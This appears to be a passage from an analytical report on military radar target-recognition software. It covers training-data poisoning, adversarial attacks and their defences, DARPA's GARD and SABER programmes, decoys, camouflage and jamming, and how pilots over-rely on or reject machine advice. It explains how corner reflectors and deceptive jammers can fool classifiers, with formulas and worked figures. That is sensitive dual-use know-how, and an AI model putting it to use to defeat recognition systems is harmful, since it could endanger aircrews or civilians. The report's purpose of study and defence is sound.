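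An opponent would find it harder to poison the training data of an air force that collects its own images than that of a company that downloads them, but many people handle the air force's images, including outside contractors who label them. Checking who supplied each image and having a second person label a sample would catch crude attacks, but would add work for the few people who can read radar images.

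An opponent might not need access to the database, because the vehicles in the pictures are its own and it can decide how they look in peacetime. If it always parked one type of launcher on gravel, a network might learn to recognise the gravel, much as networks trained on MSTAR learned to use the grass, and the launcher would then be harder to recognise elsewhere. This is only a possibility, and DARPA lists poisoning among the "theoretical" attacks that nobody has demonstrated in operational settings.

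### Defences and what they cost

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each training image to fool the network, then teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used ten steps to alter each image. Each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation overall. They add that the method often needs a larger network, which requires more computation every time it classifies an image.

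They trained three networks this way on MSTAR and tested them with a 20-step white-box attack. They tested the networks again after compressing them.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | The same two figures after compression | Size before and after, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 97.5% and 73.8% | 1.96 and 0.54 |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 92.4% and 73.1% | 228 and 12.5 |
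| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 94.1% and 82.5% | 1.01 and 0.18 |

Compressing Attn-CNN by removing parts of it made it much faster with only a small loss of accuracy under attack, which would suit a computer on board an aircraft. On a small chip with resources similar to those of chips built for space, the full version needed 17.4 milliseconds per image. A version trimmed for speed needed 3.3 milliseconds, and its accuracy under attack fell from 75.7% to 70.8%. A prescreener might pass on 3,000 suspicious spots from 100 square kilometres, and the trimmed version would process them in 10 seconds instead of 52.

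The table does not show how much the defence lowers ordinary accuracy, because the study has no normally trained networks for comparison. Lemeire and colleagues' normally trained AlexNet reached 99.7% on MSTAR, about seven points more than the 92.3% here. Some of that difference must come from the data, since they split the images at random, which makes the test easier. The defence could account for anywhere from very little to several points.

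A more serious limitation is that the networks learned to resist changes of only up to 3% per pixel. The simulated reflectors had a peak about half as bright as the brightest points on a typical vehicle, so they made far larger changes in a few places. Good results against the small changes therefore don't show that the networks would resist reflectors. Developers could train on simulated reflectors instead, but the network's resistance to real ones would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

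#### Cleaning the input

Processing the image before the network receives it is a defence that needs fewer resources. JPEG compression, the method used for ordinary photographs, discards fine detail and may discard the attacker's noise with it. Zhang and colleagues compared this with two other defences on the ResNet network. The figures are the attacker's success rates, so lower is better for the defender. The standard attack changes pixels repeatedly, as described at the start of this section.

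| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pixel attack | 79.1% | 48.3% | 77.0% | 46.2% |
| Warping attack | 81.7% | 63.0% | 79.7% | 78.6% |

Compression worked about as well as adversarial training against the standard attack, but it hardly worked against warping because it doesn't undo the distortion. An opponent who knows which defence is in place can choose an attack that the defence handles poorly. Even against the best defence in the table, the attacker succeeded nearly half the time.

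Software can also check whether an image is physically possible, for example by looking for bright points inside a shadow. This would catch some edits to the data but not real reflectors, because the images they produce are physically possible. A second sensor, such as an infrared camera, is more promising against corner reflectors, which barely change a vehicle's infrared image. A launcher that looks like a bulldozer on radar may still look like a launcher in infrared.

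#### Certified bounds

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing is the best known. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies all of them and takes the most common answer. If the vote is clear enough, a small change to the original cannot overturn it:

guaranteed radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

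Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.58. An attacker who changes all 16,384 pixels by 8/255 makes a total change of 4.0, about seven times the radius. The guarantee is correct but does not cover that attack, which is consistent with smoothing's poor results in the table. More noise would widen the radius but make the vehicle harder to recognise.

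Smoothing with 100 noisy copies per object would also increase the trimmed Attn-CNN's computing time for 3,000 objects from 10 seconds to about 17 minutes. A pilot's system could save time by using smoothing only on the few objects it is about to report as launchers.

### What DARPA's two programmes have found

The American military has worried about this since at least 2017, when an Army Research Laboratory presentation, *AI-enabled Real-time Situational Understanding at the Tactical Edge*, listed deception of machine learning as a research gap (Pham, 2017). In 2019 DARPA started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, and said existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance.

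GARD was supposed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences that work against broad categories of attack, but its best-documented results are tools. Besides APRICOT, DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory (a platform for repeatable tests of defences), the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and a set of training examples from Google. The toolbox covers attacks on inputs and training data, as well as attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training images, according to DARPA (2021).

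DARPA handed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and the 2025 budget request included no more money for the programme. Turek said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise and physical attacks. That phrase compares them with other defences but does not show how often they fail. DARPA's summary of GARD states no general conclusion and does not provide the guarantee referred to in the programme's name.

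A year after Turek's talk, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to attack military systems under realistic conditions. DARPA says it is doing this because the risks to systems in the field "remain largely unknown", which suggests that GARD had not settled the question.

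The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he pointed out that an opponent can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. The red team will combine physical attacks with hacking and electronic warfare. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. The software company Kitware has a $4 million contract to develop the physical attacks.

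SABER is due to last about two years, according to SIGNAL Media. After four months of planning, the team spends nine months on four exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, then repeats them with drones. DARPA's summary describes the programme's aims but includes no success rates. Even good results would apply only indirectly to a pilot's radar, because the programme tests autonomous vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

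### How serious is the threat?

Sceptics have a good case that these attacks matter less than the number of papers about them suggests. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) concedes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, quotes a similar criticism that researchers tend to optimise attacks for efficiency without thoroughly considering their real-world impact.

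Ordinary conditions can reduce accuracy as much as a designed attack. In Shaya's tests, new scenes alone lowered a network's accuracy by 74 points. A launcher crew might get a similar benefit by parking beside trees, which requires no knowledge of the software. Using paint and decoys doesn't require it either, and they may also fool the pilot.

The argument that paint and decoys are cheaper is weaker for radar than for video, because corner reflectors are also simple and cheap. The harder part is getting the information needed to design the attack, which includes details of the radar and either the network or a close substitute. Without a design, four reflectors fooled the simulated network 7.4% of the time.

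The threat is therefore greater if an opponent obtains the model. A drone or missile that crashes in enemy territory may carry the network's weights on a chip, and the same network may be running on every other aircraft of that type. If the developers adapted a public network, opponents may also have a close approximation of the model without capturing anything. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen warn in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI systems often contain "unpatchable bugs". A programmer can fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but this kind of weakness is spread over millions of weights. The air force would have to retrain the network, and because attacks transfer between networks, the new version might have the same weakness.

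For radar, the sceptics are probably right about the present. Changes that work in simulation are much harder to reproduce in metal in front of a real radar, and an opponent has easier options. But the sceptics' argument depends on the model staying secret, and secrecy becomes harder as air forces put recognition software on more drones and missiles that they expect to lose. It would make sense to assume that an opponent can obtain the model from any lost aircraft, and to have a differently trained replacement ready.

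A flight test could resolve much of the disagreement. An air force could park the same vehicle with no reflectors, with four placed at random and with four placed by design, and fly a radar around it each time. If the designed arrangement fooled the software no more often than the random one, the threat from reflectors would exist mostly in simulation. The test should also record how the software classified the vehicle, since a launcher mistaken for a howitzer is still likely to be attacked.

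## How do decoys, camouflage and jamming mislead recognition systems?

An opponent can use decoys, camouflage and radar jamming without knowing anything about the recognition software. DARPA gave decoys as one reason for starting TRACE, but most of the evidence from wars concerns human viewers of video rather than software.

### What a decoy has to reproduce

To fool a video camera, a decoy needs the right outline, size and colour. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steelmaker, builds decoys from plastic foam, plumbing and scrap, according to The Wall Street Journal (2023). Its workers began by working from pictures of weapons on the internet. They need four days to build a copy of a D-20 howitzer, two weeks for an American M777 and a month for a large radar unit.

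To fool an infrared camera, a decoy also has to be warm in the right places. Foam and fabric heat up and cool down much faster than several tonnes of steel, so a decoy that matches a real gun at noon may stand out after sunset. Firing heats a real gun's barrel, and Metinvest's workers imitated this by setting off agricultural smoke bombs inside the fake one.

Foam, fabric and dry wood reflect radar pulses only weakly, so a wooden launcher that looks perfect in video may be very faint in a radar image. The builder can add corner reflectors. For one made of three triangular plates, the strongest return is

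σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ is the wavelength. The result, σ, is the radar cross-section, which for a large metal sphere equals the area of its outline. With 30-centimetre edges and a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, it is about 35 square metres, so a reflector that fits in a rucksack can be as bright as a metal sphere almost 7 metres across.

It is easy to make a decoy bright on radar, but harder to arrange its bright points like those of a real launcher and make them change as the launcher's would when the aircraft flies past. The decoy also needs a radar shadow. Radar pulses pass through fabric, so it casts only a faint shadow unless there is foil or metal mesh underneath.

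Troops also have to dig trenches around a decoy and cover it with a camouflage net, as they would a real weapon. The Russians are "not fools," the head of Metinvest's workshop told The Wall Street Journal. A classifier that receives only a small patch around each object has little of this context, so it might label a decoy howitzer in an untouched field as real when an analyst would be suspicious.

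### Kosovo in 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces' attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population. Yugoslav troops built decoy tanks out of milk-carton material and set up stoves with their chimneys angled like gun barrels. They put water containers in some decoys so that the sun would warm them. A Yugoslav official quoted in The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* said troops also fired missiles, then replaced the missile batteries with mock-ups. In an account published by NDU Press (2019), a NATO pilot recalls seeing more and more decoys as the war went on.

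How often NATO hit decoys is disputed. Aircrews reported 181 strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, and The Independent published NATO's breakdown of those strikes in September 1999.

| NATO's finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Hit supported by several other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of a hit | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

Decoys thus accounted for at least 5% of these strikes. The share would be 38% if all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, but many of those probably missed. Across all types of vehicle and gun, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) counts 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2%. Its author, Rebecca Grant, had consulted for the Air Force on the analysis of the campaign. The same magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* (2000) calls the decoy problem a myth, but quotes an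 American general, Robert Scales, who thought the decoys had been effective against aerial observers and image interpreters.

One weakness of the 2% figure is that NATO validated a strike if one other source supported the aircrew's report, and that source could be cockpit video. A decoy good enough to fool the pilot would probably also look like a tank in the video. Slightly more than half of the validated strikes had only two sources.

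In May 2000 Newsweek reported that NATO had destroyed only 14 tanks and accused the Air Force of a cover-up. A British government answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, explains part of the difference, since the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. The main disagreement is about the other 67 vehicles, which left no wreck. NATO argued that the Yugoslav army had towed them away.

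All these counts cover only decoys that NATO hit. Nobody can calculate how often a decoy worked without knowing how many the pilots saw and ignored.

### Wooden launchers and foam guns in Ukraine

In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American truck-mounted rocket launchers, including HIMARS. Russian drones found the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, according to an unnamed senior Ukrainian official. Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, which fits the official's account, but exaggeration would explain the claim equally well.

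By October 2023 Metinvest had supplied 250 decoys, and the head of its workshop said that about half had been struck. Both figures come from people with an interest in the decoys' success. A strike does not prove that anyone took the decoy for a real gun, because a drone operator who was unsure may have attacked anyway. Still, the cases suggest that the right shape is often enough to draw a strike when a drone's video is the main evidence. Thermal cameras exposed some decoys because they were cold, so Metinvest started heating the barrels.

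### Tyres on Russian bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* notes that Ukraine had recently begun to use missiles with infrared cameras that compare the scene with stored images of targets. Other observers thought the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from drones.

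Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The effect is plausible because the tyres change the wings' texture in video and their heat pattern in infrared, and few training images would show an aircraft covered in tyres.

Moore's statement is better evidence of the tyres' effect than of Russia's motive, which The War Zone takes it to confirm. She cited no information about Russian intentions. A few months earlier, in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*, her colleague Michael Foster had said only that the tyres were "presumably" a defence against targeting. Neither gave a failure rate or named a model, and neither article reports a missile that missed a bomber because of tyres.

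Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels. A painting has the right outline from above but no height, so it casts no shadow and would barely show up on radar. Software that relies mainly on outlines in video could still mistake it for a bomber.

### Hiding under constant surveillance

Drones now watch the front in Ukraine almost continuously, so neither side can gather a large force without exposing it to attack. *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that General Bruno Baratz, who heads the French Army's Future Combat Command, wants to restore what he calls "opacity". The methods he is considering include physical decoys, simulated command posts that deceive electronic sensors, and jamming. At an event in September 2026, a French brigade displayed an inflatable howitzer and an inflatable armoured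 vehicle. Baratz wants to mislead the opponent's sensors long enough to concentrate troops and attack, and does not expect to hide an army permanently.

Better sensors are making it harder to hide targets or pass off decoys as real. Baratz said that analysis of images taken in many wavelengths is starting to reveal what is under trees. In 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone by itself. He said a decoy must also imitate the aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it.

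Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, argue that camouflage can't suppress every physical difference at once. They put three kinds of camera on a drone. One records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, in which paint and leaves of the same green may differ. Another measures polarisation, which depends on a surface's smoothness and material. The third records heat. Using all three, the system detected five types of camouflaged vehicle with a mean average precision of 82.7%. Each vehicle filled less than 0.031% of the image, and processing took 16 milliseconds.

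The result is promising for finding hidden vehicles, but it does not show whether the system would reject decoys. Wang and colleagues collected the images themselves, and accuracy could fall in new terrain, as it does for other networks. They acknowledge that special coatings can weaken the heat signal and that common camouflage fabrics may weaken the polarisation signal.

### Jamming and false echoes

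A jammer uses a transmitter to interfere with the radar. *Adaptive Barrage Jamming Against SAR Based on Prior Information and Scene Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes between barrage jamming, which covers part of the image with noise, and deceptive jamming, which adds false objects to it.

Barrage jamming is simpler but needs more power. When the radar combines echoes from 1,000 pulses, those from a real object add up while random noise partly cancels, so the object becomes 1,000 times stronger relative to the noise. Some jammers therefore record the radar's pulse, mix it with noise and send it back, so that the processing strengthens the jamming too. The 2025 study simulates a version that directs its power at chosen parts of the scene.

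A CFAR detector raises its threshold when noise increases. In the earlier example with 32 neighbouring cells and an echo 100 times as strong as the background, jamming that makes the background ten times stronger cuts the detection probability from 84% to 22%. The false-alarm rate stays the same, so the list of reports gets shorter. A person looking at the image would probably notice the bright patch of noise, but not what was under it.

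A deceptive jammer records each pulse and returns it after a delay. A delay of two microseconds makes an object appear 300 metres beyond the jammer. To place it at a chosen point along the flight path as well, the jammer has to change the delay from pulse to pulse. The extra distance it must imitate at time t is roughly

ΔR(t) = y + x²/(2R) − xvt/R

where y is how far the false object lies beyond the jammer, x is its offset along the flight path, R is the radar's closest distance to the jammer and v is the aircraft's speed. For y = 300 metres, x = 200 metres, R = 40 kilometres and v = 200 metres per second, the extra distance starts at 300.5 metres and shrinks by one metre per second. The radar needs about ten seconds to collect an image with 0.3-metre detail at this range.

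A wrong value for the aircraft's speed or distance puts the false object in the wrong place, and irregular errors of even a centimetre can blur it. A convincing fake launcher also needs many bright points, each with its own delay. As with reflectors, this deception is easier against a satellite than against an aircraft.

If the jammer succeeds, the false launcher is bright enough for the prescreener, the right size for the discriminator and similar to the classifier's examples, so the system may report with high confidence that an empty field contains a launcher. Sun and Zhu (2023), in *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering*, warn that such objects are difficult to identify or remove with traditional methods. Because the rest of the image may look normal, *Evaluation of Deceptive Jamming Effect on SAR Based on Visual Consistency* assesses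 the effect on detection, recognition and the meaning of the scene instead of using ordinary measures of image quality.

Jammers can also create dense groups of false targets, a type of jamming listed in *AWSPNet* (2025). These could hide a real vehicle as well as distract from it, because strong echoes nearby raise the CFAR detection threshold.

A jammer can add a launcher's echoes but cannot stop the ground behind the false launcher from reflecting, so the false launcher has no shadow. Software could check for the missing shadow. The radar can also vary its pulses, as Sun and Zhu propose. If each pulse starts at a different point in its wave cycle, copies of an earlier pulse no longer add up properly. This would be less effective against a jammer fast enough to return the current pulse.

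### Combining sensors

The usual defence is to compare sensors that measure different things. Suppose a decoy fools a radar system 20% of the time and an infrared system 20% of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, it fools both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they are related, the probability is

P(both fooled) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the probability for each sensor and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p = 20%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, and a correlation of 1 gives 20%, so the second sensor adds nothing. A builder who puts both reflectors and a heater in a decoy pushes the correlation up, and probably p too.

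In an area with 10 launchers and 30 decoys, a sensor that detects 90% of launchers and mistakes 20% of decoys for launchers would report nine launchers and six decoys, so 60% of its reports would be right. Requiring two such sensors to agree would leave about eight launchers and one decoy, raising the share to 87%, if their errors were unrelated. If every decoy that fooled one sensor also fooled the other, about eight launchers and six decoys would remain. The share would then be 57%, slightly worse than with one sensor, because the second sensor would still reject some real launchers.

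Camouflage creates the opposite problem, because a system that requires both sensors to agree will miss a vehicle hidden from either one. The table is based on the assumptions that a decoy fools each sensor 20% of the time, camouflage hides a vehicle from each sensor 20% of the time, and all errors are independent.

| The system reports a target if | Decoys reported | Camouflaged vehicles missed |
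|---|---|---|
| its only sensor detects one | 20% | 20% |
| either of two sensors detects one | 36% | 4% |
| both of two sensors detect one | 4% | 36% |
| at least two of three sensors detect one | 10% | 10% |

With two sensors, the air force has to choose which kind of deception to guard against more, while a third sensor improves protection against both. Wang and colleagues use a similar principle, matching the detections from two cameras and checking them against a third. But all their cameras need a clear view. A pilot who images a launcher by radar through cloud from 40 kilometres away may have no second sensor that can detect it.

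### Training on decoys

Developers can also add images of decoys, labelled as decoys, to the training data. Moore objects that opponents can change their methods faster than developers can retrain. If a new model takes six months, she said, the opponent can replace the tyres with something else the next day. In 2024 Central Command asked companies for tools that would let analysts build a new model in seven days or less. Even if the tools met that target, retraining would still take longer than laying out tyres.

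Training can only use differences that the sensor records. If 30 decoys look exactly like 10 launchers in a radar image, no amount of training can make more than a quarter of the launcher reports right.

Training against jamming has worked well in simulation. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a network that learns to separate a target's echo from the jamming. Under strong jamming, it distinguished 12 types of aircraft with average precision (the share of its identifications that were right) and recall (the share of aircraft it identified correctly) of about 93%. The network used range profiles, which are graphs of echo strength against distance, so the result does not show how well the method would work on jammed SAR images of ground vehicles.

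### A second look by a person

A person helps most when they have information that the software lacks. In a clear photograph, anyone can recognise a bomber covered in tyres. But a pilot checking the radar image in which the software found a launcher cannot see that the launcher is a decoy made of wood and reflectors.

A closer look would often reveal a decoy, but it exposes crews to the danger that automatic recognition is supposed to help them avoid. Over Kosovo, NATO at first kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet. When pilots had trouble identifying targets, it let those searching for targets descend to 5,000 feet and those attacking them to 8,000. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, still thought it better to attack apparent targets at once than to have crews circle within reach of Yugoslav fire while they checked for decoys.

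Jumper's approach makes sense if the worst outcome is a bomb wasted on a milk-carton decoy, but it is much harder to defend if the object could be a civilian lorry. The team that inspected the bombed sites in Kosovo thought it reasonable to assume that pilots had misidentified "even many civilian vehicles", according to a quotation in Newsweek's letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

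## How is the answer shown to a pilot, and do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A wrong identification does no harm if the pilot notices the mistake in time. Pilots may fail to notice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. They may also reject good advice in favour of their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. How often either happens depends partly on what the display shows and how many seconds the pilot has to decide.

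### What the pilot sees

A simple display draws a box around each suspected launcher in the radar image or video. The pilot finds the spot at once and can examine the object inside the box, but the box does not show the software's confidence score or what else the object might be. With a ranked list, such as "launcher 60%, fuel lorry 35%, tank 5%", the pilot knows to check whether the vehicle is carrying a missile or fuel. But the list takes longer to read, and a busy pilot may read only the top line.

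Lincoln Laboratory's 1997 system gave its analysts more information, including the image patch and the stored images that matched it best. A fighter's display may give the pilot much less. According to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*, the F-35's pilot relies on software to turn complex sensor readings into icons, because the aircraft engages opponents from much further away than the eye can see. A pilot can read an icon very quickly but cannot see the evidence behind it, and so can check it only against other information, such as a radio call or the known position of friendly troops.

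Checking the machine's reports takes time. In the 1997 cueing experiment, volunteers took 8.4 seconds on average to find a launcher among scattered pines. At that rate, a pilot with ten seconds could check one report. The earlier example of an area with 1,000 vehicles produced about 59 reports. Checking them all would take more than eight minutes, during which an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second would cover about 99 kilometres.

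Designers also choose what happens if the person does nothing, for example because they are tired or distracted. The system can wait for approval before attacking, or it can attack unless someone vetoes it.

### Few misses or few false alarms

The threshold for reporting an object determines how many boxes appear. Let p be the probability that an object is a launcher, M the harm from missing a launcher and F the harm from a false report. Leaving the object out costs p × M on average, and reporting it costs (1 − p) × F, so the software should report it if

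p > F / (F + M)

The same software needs a different threshold for each use. If it only suggests places to look, a false report wastes a few seconds, and if missing a launcher is 19 times as bad as that, the threshold should be 5%. If the pilot may attack based on the report, a false one could kill the driver of a civilian lorry. If commanders consider that 19 times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold should be 95%. The formula works only if the software is well calibrated. Engineers also cannot measure F and M, which are military and moral judgements.

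The threshold also affects the pilot's behaviour. If 50 of 59 reports are wrong, a pilot may soon stop looking at them. Very accurate software creates the opposite problem, overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

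### Project Overwatch

In a recent test, a fighter pilot was shown an identification made by an AI model. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced on 23 February that it had flown an F-35 with the model at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, in a project called Overwatch. The company said this was the first time a tactical AI model in flight had generated "an independent Combat ID on the pilot's display".

The model sorted emitters, not images. "Emitter" usually means a source of radio signals, such as a radar or communications equipment. The test is therefore no evidence of how well software can recognise a parked launcher, which may not be transmitting.

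The only detailed account comes from the maker, Lockheed Martin, which paid for the work itself. The company said the model resolved ambiguous identifications and shortened the pilot's decision time, but it did not publish an error rate or the number of signals, or describe the symbol on the display. "Independent" presumably means separate from the F-35's existing identification software. If so, the two can disagree, and the company did not explain what the pilot would see if they did.

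After the flight, engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. This could be an advantage, because an unfamiliar signal may come from a new threat or from a well-known radar in a different mode. The Air Force already sends its aircraft updated files on such signals. Breaking Defense reports that an update can take months for older aircraft but hours for a growing number of newer systems.

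Fast retraining can also make it harder for pilots to know when to doubt a system. They learn this from experience, and a new version may make different mistakes from the one they flew with the day before. If the automated tool mislabels a signal, the mistake can reach the cockpit on the next flight.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the pilot still reviews the identification and is entirely responsible for the decision. But Lockheed Martin justifies the system by saying that "operators don't have time to synthesize data in combat". Pilots that short of time will often be unable to check how the software combined the sensor data.

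### What a cue hides

Even a correct cue can make people miss something else. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight civilians and eight military personnel searched hilly terrain in a virtual-reality room for tanks, soldiers and land mines while also doing a monitoring task. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into an aiming mark once the target came into view.

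Some scenes also contained a nuclear device. The participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else, but they did not expect one in any particular scene. The arrow helped them find the ordinary targets but made them more likely to miss the device. Yeh and colleagues call this cognitive tunnelling.

Participants noticed the unexpected device more often when the aiming mark lay over the target in the scene than when it stayed at a fixed place on the display. They also found cued targets faster when both eyes saw the symbols, possibly because this made the symbols look brighter.

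The experiment was small, and the participants looked at still scenes without having to fly. But tunnelling could matter a great deal in an attack, because a pilot looking at a box around a launcher may not notice a bus beside it, or an air defence vehicle that the software cannot recognise.

### Wrong advice accepted, right advice ignored

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) measured over-reliance and under-reliance on an automated aid in one experiment. In it, 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had help from an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance (27% compared with 13%). This was true at every level of reliability, even though people should be much more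 suspicious of an aid that is wrong 40% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an opponent, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

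In the easier rounds, where all three features gave some information, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. But these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

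The cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Somebody who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The adjustment for practice scores makes this difference in skill less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when AI was less familiar.

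Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% is probably too high because it seems to include people who already had the right answer. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer, and the totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If right and wrong advice were about equally common, nearly 90% of the rounds with right advice would count as rejections, which is hard to believe of cadets who did so well in practice. It remains unclear how often people ignored advice they needed.

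These participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A pilot usually sees the box before forming a judgment, so automation bias could be stronger in a cockpit than in this experiment, and algorithm aversion weaker.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the same task in a larger experiment, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If aircrew behave in the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more than they should. The result for experts is less certain, since only 25 of the 9,000 people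 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

### Does a confidence figure help?

A pilot could use a figure such as 60% or 95% to decide which reports to check, but people do not always use such information well. In their experiment, Kahn and colleagues described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for the well-tested adviser and 4.6% for the other. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often for both, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made little difference to either group.

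The cadets who responded to the description of the system were no more accurate, because in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible, but a label on a pilot's display could mislead in the same way if the tests took place in a desert and the aircraft is over a snowy forest.

In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants gave the AI's numerical predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. If the AI's confidence is well calibrated, this can be a good use of limited time, because it leaves more effort for the doubtful cases. But a figure as overconfident as the Air Force missile detector's 90% would discourage pilots from checking when they most needed to.

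A display could therefore replace the confidence figure with a warning when conditions differ too much from the training data. The check on radar angles that Shaya proposed could trigger this warning. Pilots would then at least not see a precise-looking number that they have no reason to believe.

### How many errors does a reviewer remove?

Suppose 10% of the software's identifications are wrong and a careful reviewer corrects 80% of the errors. Of 1,000 identifications, 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 80, which leaves 20, an error rate of 2%.

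Now suppose the reviewer has to approve targets at speed and checks only 30% of the cases. Those cases contain about 30 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 24. The other 76 remain, an error rate of 7.6%. In general,

errors remaining = e × (1 − c × s)

where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of cases the reviewer checks and s is the share of errors that a check catches.

Better software can lead to more errors if it makes people less careful. If developers halve the error rate from 10% to 5% and the reviewer responds by checking 30% of the cases instead of all of them, 3.8% of the identifications remain wrong, compared with 2% when the reviewer checked every case from the worse software.

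The error rate after review also depends on which cases the reviewer checks. If the software sends the reviewer the 30% of cases in which it has the lowest confidence, and these contain 70% of the errors, the reviewer corrects 56 of the 100 errors and the error rate falls to 4.4%. But if the software is overconfident and those cases contain only 10% of the errors, the reviewer corrects eight and the error rate is 9.2%, which is worse than if the reviewer had checked cases at random.

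So far the reviewer has never rejected a right answer. Suppose that when checking, the reviewer wrongly overrules a share r of the right answers. Checking then reduces the total number of errors only if

r < e × s / (1 − e)

The table applies this to a reviewer who checks every case and catches 80% of the errors.

| Software's error rate | Errors left if the reviewer never overrules a right answer | Share of right answers the reviewer can overrule before checking adds errors |
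|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

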